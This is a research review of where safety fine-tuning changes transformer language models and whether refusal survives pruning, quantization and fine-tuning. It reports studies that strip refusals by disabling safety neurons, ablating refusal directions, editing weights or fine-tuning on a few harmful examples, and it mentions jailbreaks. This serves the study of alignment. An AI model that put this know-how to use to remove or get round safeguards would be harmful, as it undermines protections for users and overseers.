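# Where safety fine-tuning changes a language model, and whether that depth predicts how well it lasts

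## What safety fine-tuning is, and what depth and durability mean

Safety fine-tuning is training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. It is part of post-training, the stage that refines a base model for use. The base model comes from pretraining, an earlier stage in which the model trains on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Researchers call the model that comes out of safety fine-tuning the aligned model.

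Later changes to an aligned model can weaken or remove its refusals. Researchers have therefore asked where in the network the refusal behaviour sits, and whether its location predicts how well it will last. Both "where" and "last" have several meanings in this literature, and some apparent disagreements come from confusing those meanings.

### How a transformer turns a prompt into an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-2-7B. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for the last word of a question can include information from the words before it. The MLP is a small network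 that processes each token's vector separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the MLP's usual role as transforming features and retrieving facts.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a correction and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and layers communicate by reading from it and adding to it. Write h(k) for a token's vector after layer k, and leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Then

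h(k) = h(k−1) + attention(k) + MLP(k)

and the vector at the top of the stack equals the token's starting vector plus everything that every layer added. The model converts that top vector into a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again for the next. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, a point that *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) carries over to the study of refusal.

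A model's weights are the strengths of the connections inside its attention and MLP parts, and training adjusts them. The model reads a text with a known continuation, and the training program computes a loss, which is large when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. Together these values form the gradient, which the program uses to move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the error signal at h(k) passes unchanged to h(k−1), where it is added to the signal that comes back through layer k's attention and MLP. One badly predicted token can therefore change weights in all 32 layers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer that the developer has not frozen,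 so saying that it changed "the middle layers" means that those layers changed more than the others.

### How developers teach refusal

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with written refusals and trains the model to give those refusals high probability, token by token. The developer also includes harmless prompts with helpful answers to keep the model useful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the combined loss as α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers), with α between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may make the model less useful.

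Preference optimization trains on comparisons. For one harmful prompt the developer supplies two answers, a preferred refusal and a dispreferred compliance. The most common version, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs no separate model to score answers, as *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) notes, and *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) describes it as the standard choice for fine-tuning on a small budget. Let g(y) be the logarithm of how much more probable answer y has become since the start of DPO training. The loss for one pair is

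−log σ(β × [g(refusal) − g(compliance)])

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to the difference. The loss falls as the refusal gains on the compliance, whatever their absolute probabilities.

Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model's output probabilities. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI first used supervised training to teach the model to reason about a written safety policy before answering, then applied reinforcement learning. For the o3 model, the training rewarded correct refusal. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so a partial but harmless answer could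 earn more than a bare refusal.

The stages contribute unequally, and a later stage can partly reverse the effect of an earlier one. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. In the branch trained to follow instructions, supervised fine-tuning cut this to 3.0%, DPO raised it again, and it was 3.9% after the final reinforcement learning stage. DPO did better in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which studied refusals in Hausa, a West African language. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model wrongly refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt. The two studies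 used different models, languages and preference data, so knowing that a model was trained with DPO is not enough to predict how its refusals will change.

Any of these methods can update all the weights or only a few. The most common way of updating a few is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) kept each original weight matrix W fixed and added the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in W. B starts at zero, so the model's behavior is unchanged when training begins. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) used rank 8 for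 its safety fine-tuning of three models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. LoRA limits the form of the change inside each matrix, but the developer chooses which layers change by attaching the thin matrices to all of them or only some.

### Two meanings of depth

Layer depth is a layer's position in the model, counted from the input, and token depth is a token's position in the answer, counted from the first token. The two are independent because every token in the answer passes through every layer.

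Papers use "shallow" and "deep" to describe both layers in a model and positions in its answer. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), "shallow" means layers 0 to 6 of a 26-layer model and "middle-deep" means layers 15 to 23. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), depth means how far the model is into its answer.

Llama-2-7B-Chat, Meta's aligned version of Llama-2-7B, is shallow in one sense and not in the other. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave it 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They argue that safety fine-tuning alters mainly the first few tokens of the answer, which makes it shallow in token depth. For the same model, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, list layers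 6 to 14 of 32 as the band that earlier researchers had published as its safety layers, the ones said to carry its ability to recognise malicious requests. That band starts well above the input and ends just below the middle of the stack. (Lee and colleagues dispute that guarding such a band protects a model, but its position is not in question.)

Layer depth can describe a change to the weights, but token depth can only describe the effect of such a change on the output, because a transformer applies the same weights at every token position.

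### Weights, internal states and what the behaviour depends on

Even when "depth" means layer depth, "where did safety fine-tuning change the model?" can be three different questions. Researchers find which weights changed by subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's, layer by layer. They find which internal states changed by running both models on the same prompt and comparing their residual streams. To find which parts the refusal depends on, they have to alter the model's computation, either by deleting part of it or by copying a state from one run into another (activation patching), and check whether the model still refuses.

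Comparing weights and comparing residual streams can give different answers. Suppose fine-tuning altered only layer 10. The weights would differ only at layer 10, but the residual streams would differ there and at every later layer, because what a layer adds to the stream carries forward. A large difference in states at layer 25 would therefore not show that layer 25's weights had changed.

Finding information in a model's internal state does not prove that the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by reading a model's residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained probes on three base models that had never had safety fine-tuning, and on their aligned versions. The probes scored 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the aligned versions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of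 what such a probe detects was therefore present before safety fine-tuning.

Behaviour can change while every weight stays the same. When Qi and colleagues forced the base version of Llama-2-7B to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Behaviour can also return even though the weight edit that removed it has not been reversed. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to remove its refusals, and much of the refusal came back after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions.

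Intervention gives the strongest evidence of the three, but Barez and colleagues point out that finding and confirming a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other parts of the network can take over. This matters for durability because a later change might remove refusal without damaging the layer from which it can be restored.

### Durability against a stated change

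Durability is how much refusal behaviour survives a later change to the model, so a durability figure means little unless the change is specified. Most research looks at four kinds of change. Layer pruning deletes whole layers to make a model smaller or faster, which removes those layers' terms from the sum that forms the residual stream. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and the rounding changes the weights slightly. Harmless fine-tuning trains the model on ordinary data, such as a company's customer-service records, without intending to affect its safety. Harmful fine-tuning trains it on examples that comply with harmful requests. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for durability against changes made deliberately to remove safeguards.

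There is no strong reason to expect one model to do equally well against all four. If several layers can each produce a refusal, deleting one should do little harm. That redundancy may help little against harmful fine-tuning, because the gradient can change all the layers together in ways that directly reduce refusal. Rounding the weights, by contrast, does not target refusal or any other behavior.

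The amount of change matters as well as its kind. Lee and colleagues froze the lower 18 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and fine-tuned the rest on harmful examples. After ten examples the model still refused. After twenty-five it refused far less often, and after a hundred it almost never refused. It would therefore be correct to call this model durable under harmful fine-tuning with ten examples, but not with twenty-five or more.

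A high initial refusal rate doesn't show that refusal will last, so durability has to be tested directly. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of one model on a final 500 million tokens of pretraining data, either web text or safety-related text. Both versions then received the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. After supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on safety-related text refused no more than the other. DPO then eroded refusal in both, but that version refused 69.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 59.0% for the version trained on web text.

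Authors also choose whether to report the drop in refusal rate or the share of the original rate that remains, and the choice can reverse a ranking. A model that falls from 95% refusal to 60% loses 35 percentage points and keeps 63% of its original rate. A model that falls from 50% to 25% loses fewer points, 25, but also keeps a smaller share, 50%.

### Measuring refusal

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. A high rate is desirable on harmful prompts, but on harmless ones it is a fault called over-refusal. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts for which the model gives real help. Many papers call this the attack success rate, but Qi and colleagues use that term only for tests in which someone is attacking the model, and otherwise call it the harmfulness rate.

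A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score if only refusals of harmful prompts are counted. The refusal gap corrects for this by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts and 15% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, while one that refuses everything has a gap of 0. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap with harmless prompts on the same themes as the harmful ones, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything on a given subject. The last three rows below show its results for undisguised prompts.

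| Model | Refusal, harmful prompts | Refusal, harmless prompts | Refusal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Same gap, more permissive | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Refuses everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Refuses nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

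If a later change moved a model from the first row to the second, the gap would stay at 0.80, but the share of harmful prompts it failed to refuse would triple, from 5% to 15%. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts separately from its threshold for refusing. It treats a refused harmful prompt as a hit and a refused harmless one as a false alarm. The measure d′ is how well refusals separate the two sets of prompts, and c is the threshold, with a lower c meaning more refusals. Leaving aside a small-sample correction, both rows have a d′ of about 2.68, but c rises from −0.30 to +0.30. The model would therefore distinguish harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, but answer both more readily.

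Refusal and harmful compliance rates also do not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither. The *Olmo 3* (2025) report defines refusal accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, which assumes that every answer is one or the other. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal detector with a separate safety classifier on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts, and the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of those disagreements, the detector found no refusal but the classifier rated the answer safe. Vague or off-topic replies can produce this result, as can the partial answers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give.

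Safety levels from different studies are also hard to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations differ in their test protocols, in the judges that score the answers and in how many attempts they allow an attacker. The unsafe rates of the OLMo 3 base model (39.0%) and the Llama-2 base model (68.6%) come from different prompts and judges, so they do not show that OLMo 3 is safer. Comparing a model before and after a later change within one study avoids much of this problem, provided that the change has not broken the model. Lee and colleagues therefore count a refusal only if the original model assigns its wording a reasonably high probability, which screens out gibberish that happens to contain "I cannot".

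## Which layers carry refusal, and why studies disagree

Researchers have located refusal in a band of middle layers, in roughly the first ten layers, in the MLP weights of layers 8 to 11, and in the last layers. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because the methods measure different things, and a layer can matter a great deal by one measure and hardly at all by another. Some researchers compare what a model computes for harmful and harmless prompts. Others disable part of the model and check whether refusal disappears, or copy part of an aligned model into its base model and check whether refusal appears.

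### Comparing internal states

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) starts by comparing how aligned models represent harmful and harmless questions, without changing the models. The researchers gave four models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, after every layer. They then drew random pairs, either two harmless questions or one harmless and one harmful, and measured the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

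In the first few layers, both kinds of pair were about equally similar. Over a range of middle layers, similarity fell faster for the mixed pairs, before the gap levelled off. The layers where the gap widened were the first estimate of the "safety layers". In slides with the paper's title, Baek adds that the base models did not show the same pattern, and concludes that the safety layers seem to emerge from safety fine-tuning. That comparison covers only three of the four models because Phi-3 has no published base version.

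This is compatible with the probes of Lee and colleagues, which separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in base models as in aligned ones, because a probe can separate vectors that point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a harmless and a harmful prompt give the vectors (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), where only the second number reflects harmfulness. Their cosine similarity is 0.995, an angle of less than 6 degrees, yet a probe that checks the sign of the second number separates them perfectly. If safety fine-tuning enlarges the second number to 5 and −5, the similarity falls to 0.6 and the angle grows to 53 degrees, but the probe does no better than before. A widening gap therefore marks the layers where the difference becomes large compared with the rest of the vector. A smaller difference may already have existed in earlier layers or before safety fine-tuning.

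The answer also depends on whether a researcher looks for the layer where the difference starts to grow or the layer where it is largest. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked for peaks in the signals associated with harmful and harmless prompts, using eight languages and a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. In Qwen and Gemma, every peak was in the late layers. Llama's peaks were also late, except for three in the middle layers, including the signal for harmful English prompts, which peaked at layer 19. A difference that starts in the middle layers can still peak late, because the residual stream carries it forward.

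For the same reason, refusal doesn't necessarily depend on the layers where the gap starts or peaks. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) found that cosine similarity poorly predicts how much a model's performance drops when a layer is removed. Their result concerns general ability, but there is no obvious reason refusal should be an exception.

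### Scaling the weights of a range of layers

To set exact boundaries, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* goes on to an intervention. The researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and counted how many of 731 harmless questions the model then refused. The questions contained words that look dangerous out of context, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The researchers extended the range one layer at a time. With a constant above 1, they expected refusals to rise for as long as each new layer contributed to safety, and to fall once the added layers did not, since those would dilute the effect. The peak then marked the upper end of the range. (For Phi-3 they used a constant below 1 and looked for the lowest point.)

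Baek lists the final ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Gemma-2B has only 18 layers and the other three have 32, so the same layer number is relatively deeper in Gemma. Layers 6 to 12 run from about a fifth to under two-fifths of the way through Llama-3-8B, while layers 6 to 11 run from a third to three-fifths of the way through Gemma.

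Unlike comparing states, scaling changes the model's behaviour. But it uses over-refusal as a stand-in for the refusal of harmful requests, and multiplying all of a layer's weights disturbs everything else the layer does. It also assumes that the relevant layers are adjacent.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated both stages on the same four models. When they compared states, the three phases appeared at about the same layers with the original harmful questions and with each of nine new sets. They did not reproduce the scaling results. The original code for classifying answers as refusals was unavailable, so they tried keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. Neither method matched the published number of refusals for Llama-2, even before any scaling. For Phi-3, the lowest point seemed to come at the last layer instead of layer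 15.

A different judge might explain a different count, but the results also varied when Li and colleagues kept the GPT-4 judge and changed the questions. They drew two new sets of 731 questions from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Llama-2's curves on these sets had several peaks, and its candidate upper limits across the question sets were layers 16, 20, 24 and 29. Llama-3's were layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve on the original questions was too smooth to give a precise limit. It is therefore fairly well established that these models begin to treat harmful prompts differently in the middle layers, but the exact ranges, which later researchers have used to choose layers to freeze, are much less certain.

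### Probes and refusal directions

A probe trained on the residual stream at one layer can detect refusal accurately even if that layer inherited the distinction from an earlier one. Plotting probe accuracy against layer depth therefore does not reliably show where refusal happens. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) makes the related point that strong average detection leaves it unclear how evidence about safety forms across the layers.

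A refusal direction is a stricter test because researchers use it to change the model's behaviour. They usually start by subtracting the average internal state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the direction r. Any state h splits into a part along r, whose size is the dot product r · h, and a remainder. If refusal depends on r, removing the part along r should reduce refusal, and adding to it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

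Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported both effects in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment*, they found that one extracted direction strongly mediated refusal in each model they studied. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argued instead that many directions can mediate refusal and that together they form a cone with several dimensions.

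Neither finding shows which layers produce refusal. All layers write to the same residual stream, so the attention and MLP parts of a dozen layers could each add a little along r, and removing r would erase all of these contributions at once. A single direction is therefore compatible with refusal that comes from one layer or from most of them. To find out which layers write along r, researchers have to examine each layer's outputs or weights.

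### Disabling neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, went to the weights. They define a neuron as one row or one column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the MLP part of a layer. To score a neuron on a prompt, they set its weights to zero and measured how far the layer's output moved:

importance = ‖h(without the neuron) − h(with it)‖

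A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score passes a threshold on every prompt in a set of harmful queries. In practice, the study used a faster approximation that scores many neurons in parallel.

Disabling about 0.5% of neurons chosen this way raised average harmful compliance from 4.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 19.0% to 82.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 36.7% to 86.5% in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised it to only 6.0%, 21.9% and 38.6%. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics fell by between one and three points, so the models still worked.

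Most of these neurons were in attention (77% in Llama-2-7B-Chat), although attention has fewer than half as many weights as the MLPs. Refusal also depended mainly on the neurons in early layers. When Zhao and colleagues disabled safety neurons from the first layer upwards, refusal had almost completely broken down by layer 10 in Llama-2 and Mistral and by layer 16 in Llama-3. When they worked down from the last layer, it broke down only after they had disabled nearly all of them. They argue that attention matters because recognising a threat depends on understanding the prompt, which they regard as attention's job, and needs little of the knowledge stored in the MLPs.

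The score is high for any neuron that strongly affects how the model processes harmful queries, including neurons that would affect harmless text just as much. The disabling experiment, rather than the score, gives good evidence that the selected neurons have a special connection with refusal. But it shows what refusal depends on, which may differ from what safety fine-tuning changed. Disabling neurons can prevent a refusal because the model no longer recognises the request as harmful, even if it learned to recognise harm during pretraining.

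### Moving weights from an aligned model into its base model

Transplanting weights tests the opposite dependence, by copying some of an aligned model's weights into the matching positions in its base model and checking whether the hybrid refuses. *Localizing Safety Alignment* did this with two pairs of models. The first is a 28-layer DeepSeek model built on the Qwen architecture and RealSafe-R1-7B, which was made by training that model on about 15,000 safety examples. The second is the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and a version that an independent developer fine-tuned on safety data. The researchers kept only harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the base model answered, up to 30 from each of three benchmarks, and read every answer themselves.

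The table gives the number of refusals out of 30. The top two rows are transplants across all layers, and the bottom two include both attention and MLP weights.

| Weights moved | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
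| Lower half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Upper half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Transplanting MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting attention weights in all six comparisons. In a larger test on the Qwen pair, the MLP hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and the attention hybrid refused 8. Part of this gap may be due to size, because the comparison did not adjust for the number of weights moved. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP matrices hold about four times as many weights as the attention matrices. The MLP hybrid also over-refused. The larger test included 100 harmless prompts, selected because the aligned model refused them and the base model did not, and the MLP hybrid refused 33 of them. The hybrid with the upper half of the aligned model's layers refused only 44 harmful prompts but just 7 harmless ones, so it distinguished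 between the two rather better.

The evidence on depth is weaker than the evidence on MLPs. The researchers divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search, starting from the base model and repeatedly adding whichever remaining block raised refusals most. The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, but two of those wins were tie-breaks on SGXSTest. In the Qwen pair, that block and four others each produced 3 refusals, and in the Llama pair no block produced any. The researchers broke ties by counting answers that were safe without being refusals. The block's outright wins in the Llama pair came from 2 refusals on one benchmark and 1 on another.

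With 100 prompts, the same block again produced the most refusals in the Qwen pair, with 13, but the block at layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and a difference of two prompts is too small to rank them. The middle of the stack also didn't stand out when the researchers moved five consecutive layers with their attention weights. The first five, the middle five and the last five each produced 8 refusals out of 100. Searching for a single best block also hides a difference between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, the lower half of the stack produced 18 and 10 refusals on two of the three benchmarks, while the upper half produced none on either. In the Qwen pair, the upper half produced at least as many refusals as the lower half.

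Interactions between blocks may explain why the small transplants did so little. On TwinPrompt, the eight MLP blocks of the Llama pair produced a total of 3 refusals when moved one at a time and 21 when moved together. But adding blocks sometimes reduced refusals. In the larger test on the Qwen pair, six blocks gave 64 refusals and all seven gave 61, and in five of the six original searches at least one added block lowered the count. An aligned model's weights adapt to each other during training, and a hybrid separates some of the weights that work together. A block that produces no refusals when moved alone may therefore still be essential in the aligned model.

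### How a small change to the weights can redirect harmful prompts

These experiments locate refusal but do not show how safety fine-tuning changes a weight matrix. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied that question in a small transformer trained on an artificial language, where they controlled exactly which inputs were unsafe. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, because harm usually depends on the combination. Designing a bicycle is fine, and so is writing a history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. Safety fine-tuning taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with a single token that stood for a refusal.

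Let W be the first weight matrix in a layer's MLP before safety fine-tuning, and ΔW the change that safety fine-tuning makes to it. For an input vector a, the MLP then computes Wa + ΔWa. A standard decomposition writes the second term as a sum:

ΔWa = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is an input direction the change responds to, each uᵢ is the output direction it writes to, and σᵢ is the strength of the connection. Jain and colleagues found that unsafe inputs lined up with the main vᵢ, while for safe inputs vᵢ · a was close to zero. The uᵢ lay mostly outside the directions that W itself can produce.

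A two-dimensional example shows why this works. Suppose the first number in a represents a prompt's topic and the second its harmfulness. W copies the topic into the first output and ignores harmfulness, while ΔW copies half the harmfulness into the second output. A safe prompt (3, 0) gives (3, 0) before and after the change, while an unsafe prompt (3, 2) gives (3, 0) before and (3, 1) after. The change is small and doesn't affect safe prompts, but it moves the outputs for unsafe prompts in a direction where W's output is always zero, and later layers can respond to that by refusing.

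In the trained models, this produced two clusters of internal states. After safety fine-tuning, one direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs, while the largest direction among safe inputs accounted for 12%, which fits the idea of a dominant refusal direction. The researchers also added different multiples of ΔW, the weight change from fine-tuning, to the original weights. Raising the multiple from zero to one mainly affected unsafe inputs. Raising it above one made a model trained with supervised fine-tuning harder to jailbreak (trick into complying with a disguised harmful request) without hurting its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced internal states close to those of safe inputs, so ΔW had little effect on them.

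The account explains how a small change can have a large and selective effect, but it does not establish which layers change. Jain and colleagues mainly examined the MLP weights of the last two layers, which they chose because the clusters were furthest apart there. The clusters could also be furthest apart there if they began to separate in earlier layers and the gap grew with depth. Jain and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but for those models they compared the pretrained and published chat versions, so the measured change includes training to follow instructions as well as training to refuse.

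### Whether different prompts pick out the same region

Researchers usually locate a safety region with one set of harmful prompts. If the region is a real feature of the model, another reasonable set should identify the same region. Li and colleagues tested this with ten sets of prompts for each of four published methods. One method locates safety layers, and another locates safety neurons. A third scores individual weights by their effect on either the loss on refusals (SNIP) or a layer's output (Wanda). The fourth, NLSR, selects the largest values in the LoRA matrices of a model given extra safety training.

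They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components that every set of prompts selects divided by the number that at least one selects:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|

Suppose three sets of prompts select weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, {2, 3, 4, 5} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. All three share weights 3 and 4, out of six in total, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. If weight 3 also matters for ordinary, harmless prompts, removing it leaves {1, 2, 4}, {2, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}. These share one weight out of five, so the IoU falls to 0.20. Li and colleagues used a set of harmless instructions to make this correction, because a weight that matters for every prompt will appear in every safety region even though it has nothing to do with safety.

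The table shows the range of IoU values across models and settings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Method | What it selects | IoU, ten prompt sets | IoU after removing weights shared with ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
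| Safety layers | Whole layers | No result | No result |

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably identify a stable region. That is fair, but IoU across ten sets is a demanding measure. In the worked example, the first two selections share three of five weights, an IoU of 0.60, and adding the third cuts it to 0.33. The methods also did far better than chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost none in common, while SNIP at that setting scored 0.29 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which means that at least 29% of the weights chosen with any one set were chosen with all ten. This suggests a common core of weights and a larger group that depends on the prompts.

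Some of that dependence follows the subject matter. Nine of the ten sets used for safety neurons in Llama-3-8B-Instruct came from the same source and had almost identical average meaning. Adding the last of those nine, after the other eight and the original set, lowered the corrected IoU by only 3.3%. In the reverse order, adding the original set last lowered it by 23.7%. The researchers then built sets that each covered one type of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. SNIP and Wanda selected more similar weights when the sets had more similar meanings, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For safety neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

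The test also provides little information about layer depth. Two sets of prompts could select entirely different weights from the same three layers, giving an IoU of 0 despite a perfect match in depth. Low overlap is a problem for protecting a particular list of weights, but much less of a problem for the claim that refusal depends mainly on the lower half of the model's layers.

### Where the disagreement comes from

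Studies disagree partly because they use different models. *Localizing Safety Alignment* applied the same transplants and scoring to two model pairs, but the lower half of the layers transferred more refusal than the upper half only in the Llama pair. Safety neurons broke down at layer 10 in two models and at layer 16 in a third. Results also depend on the prompts, including their language as well as their wording. Zhao and colleagues found that safety neurons for English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese typically overlapped by less than 30% between languages.

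Method is probably the main reason studies disagree, because results differ even for a single model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, scaling pointed to layers 6 to 14, disabling neurons pointed to the first 10 layers and mostly to attention, and the clusters found by Jain and colleagues were clearest near the top. These results disagree only modestly about depth, since the first two ranges overlap and the third result concerns the size of a difference that accumulates from layer to layer.

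The conflict between attention and MLPs is sharper, and it can't yet be attributed to method alone because the transplant and neuron studies tested different models. They could both be right if refusal needs an early step, mainly in attention, that identifies the request, and a later step, mainly in MLPs, that turns this into a refusal. If the base model can already do the early step, disabling that step would destroy refusal, but only transplanting the later step would add refusal to the base model. The probe results on base models support this explanation, as does the evidence that safety fine-tuning makes small MLP changes that respond to unsafe inputs.

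A result from Zhao and colleagues complicates that explanation. They trained only the safety neurons of three base models, and average harmful compliance across four kinds of attack fell from nearly 100% to between 5.3% and 13.8%. The procedure was similar to the one they used for the models they had already tested in aligned form, which used 50 examples of refusals. If most of the safety neurons in the base models were in attention, as they were in Llama-2-7B-Chat, training can also produce refusal through attention. Running the transplants and the disabling experiment on the same pair of models, with the same prompts, would show how far the two-step explanation holds.

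Refusal may have no fixed region. Li and colleagues suggest that the parts of a model involved in refusal may vary with the prompt, or that other neurons may take over when some are frozen or damaged. The stable results at the level of layers and the shared core of weights are evidence against the extreme version of this view, but refusal could still depend on a broad and fairly consistent range of layers without depending on a single list of weights within it. Training can produce refusal through different parts of the same architecture, so its location in a given model must depend partly on how the developer trained it.

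## What decides the depth of the change: gradients, architecture and training method

When developers fine-tune all the layers of a language model, its internal states usually change most near the output. This may be because later layers are where a model naturally takes on new behaviour, in which case the model's design largely determines which layers safety training changes most. Alternatively, training may simply give those layers larger updates, and a developer could then shift the change to other layers by adjusting the optimizer.

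Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, documented the pattern in Mistral-7B and in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the largest model, supervised fine-tuning left the internal states almost unchanged up to layer 56, and the difference then grew quickly towards the output. When they fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model themselves, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those of the early layers. They suggest that the training signal is strongest at the output and fades on its way down the stack. (It also fades along the answer, which is a matter of token depth.)

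This fading is not inevitable, because the residual stream passes the error signal down unchanged. Most fine-tuning also uses Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so a layer with small gradients can still take large steps. To test whether update size explains the pattern, a researcher has to hold update size fixed.

### Measuring change at each depth

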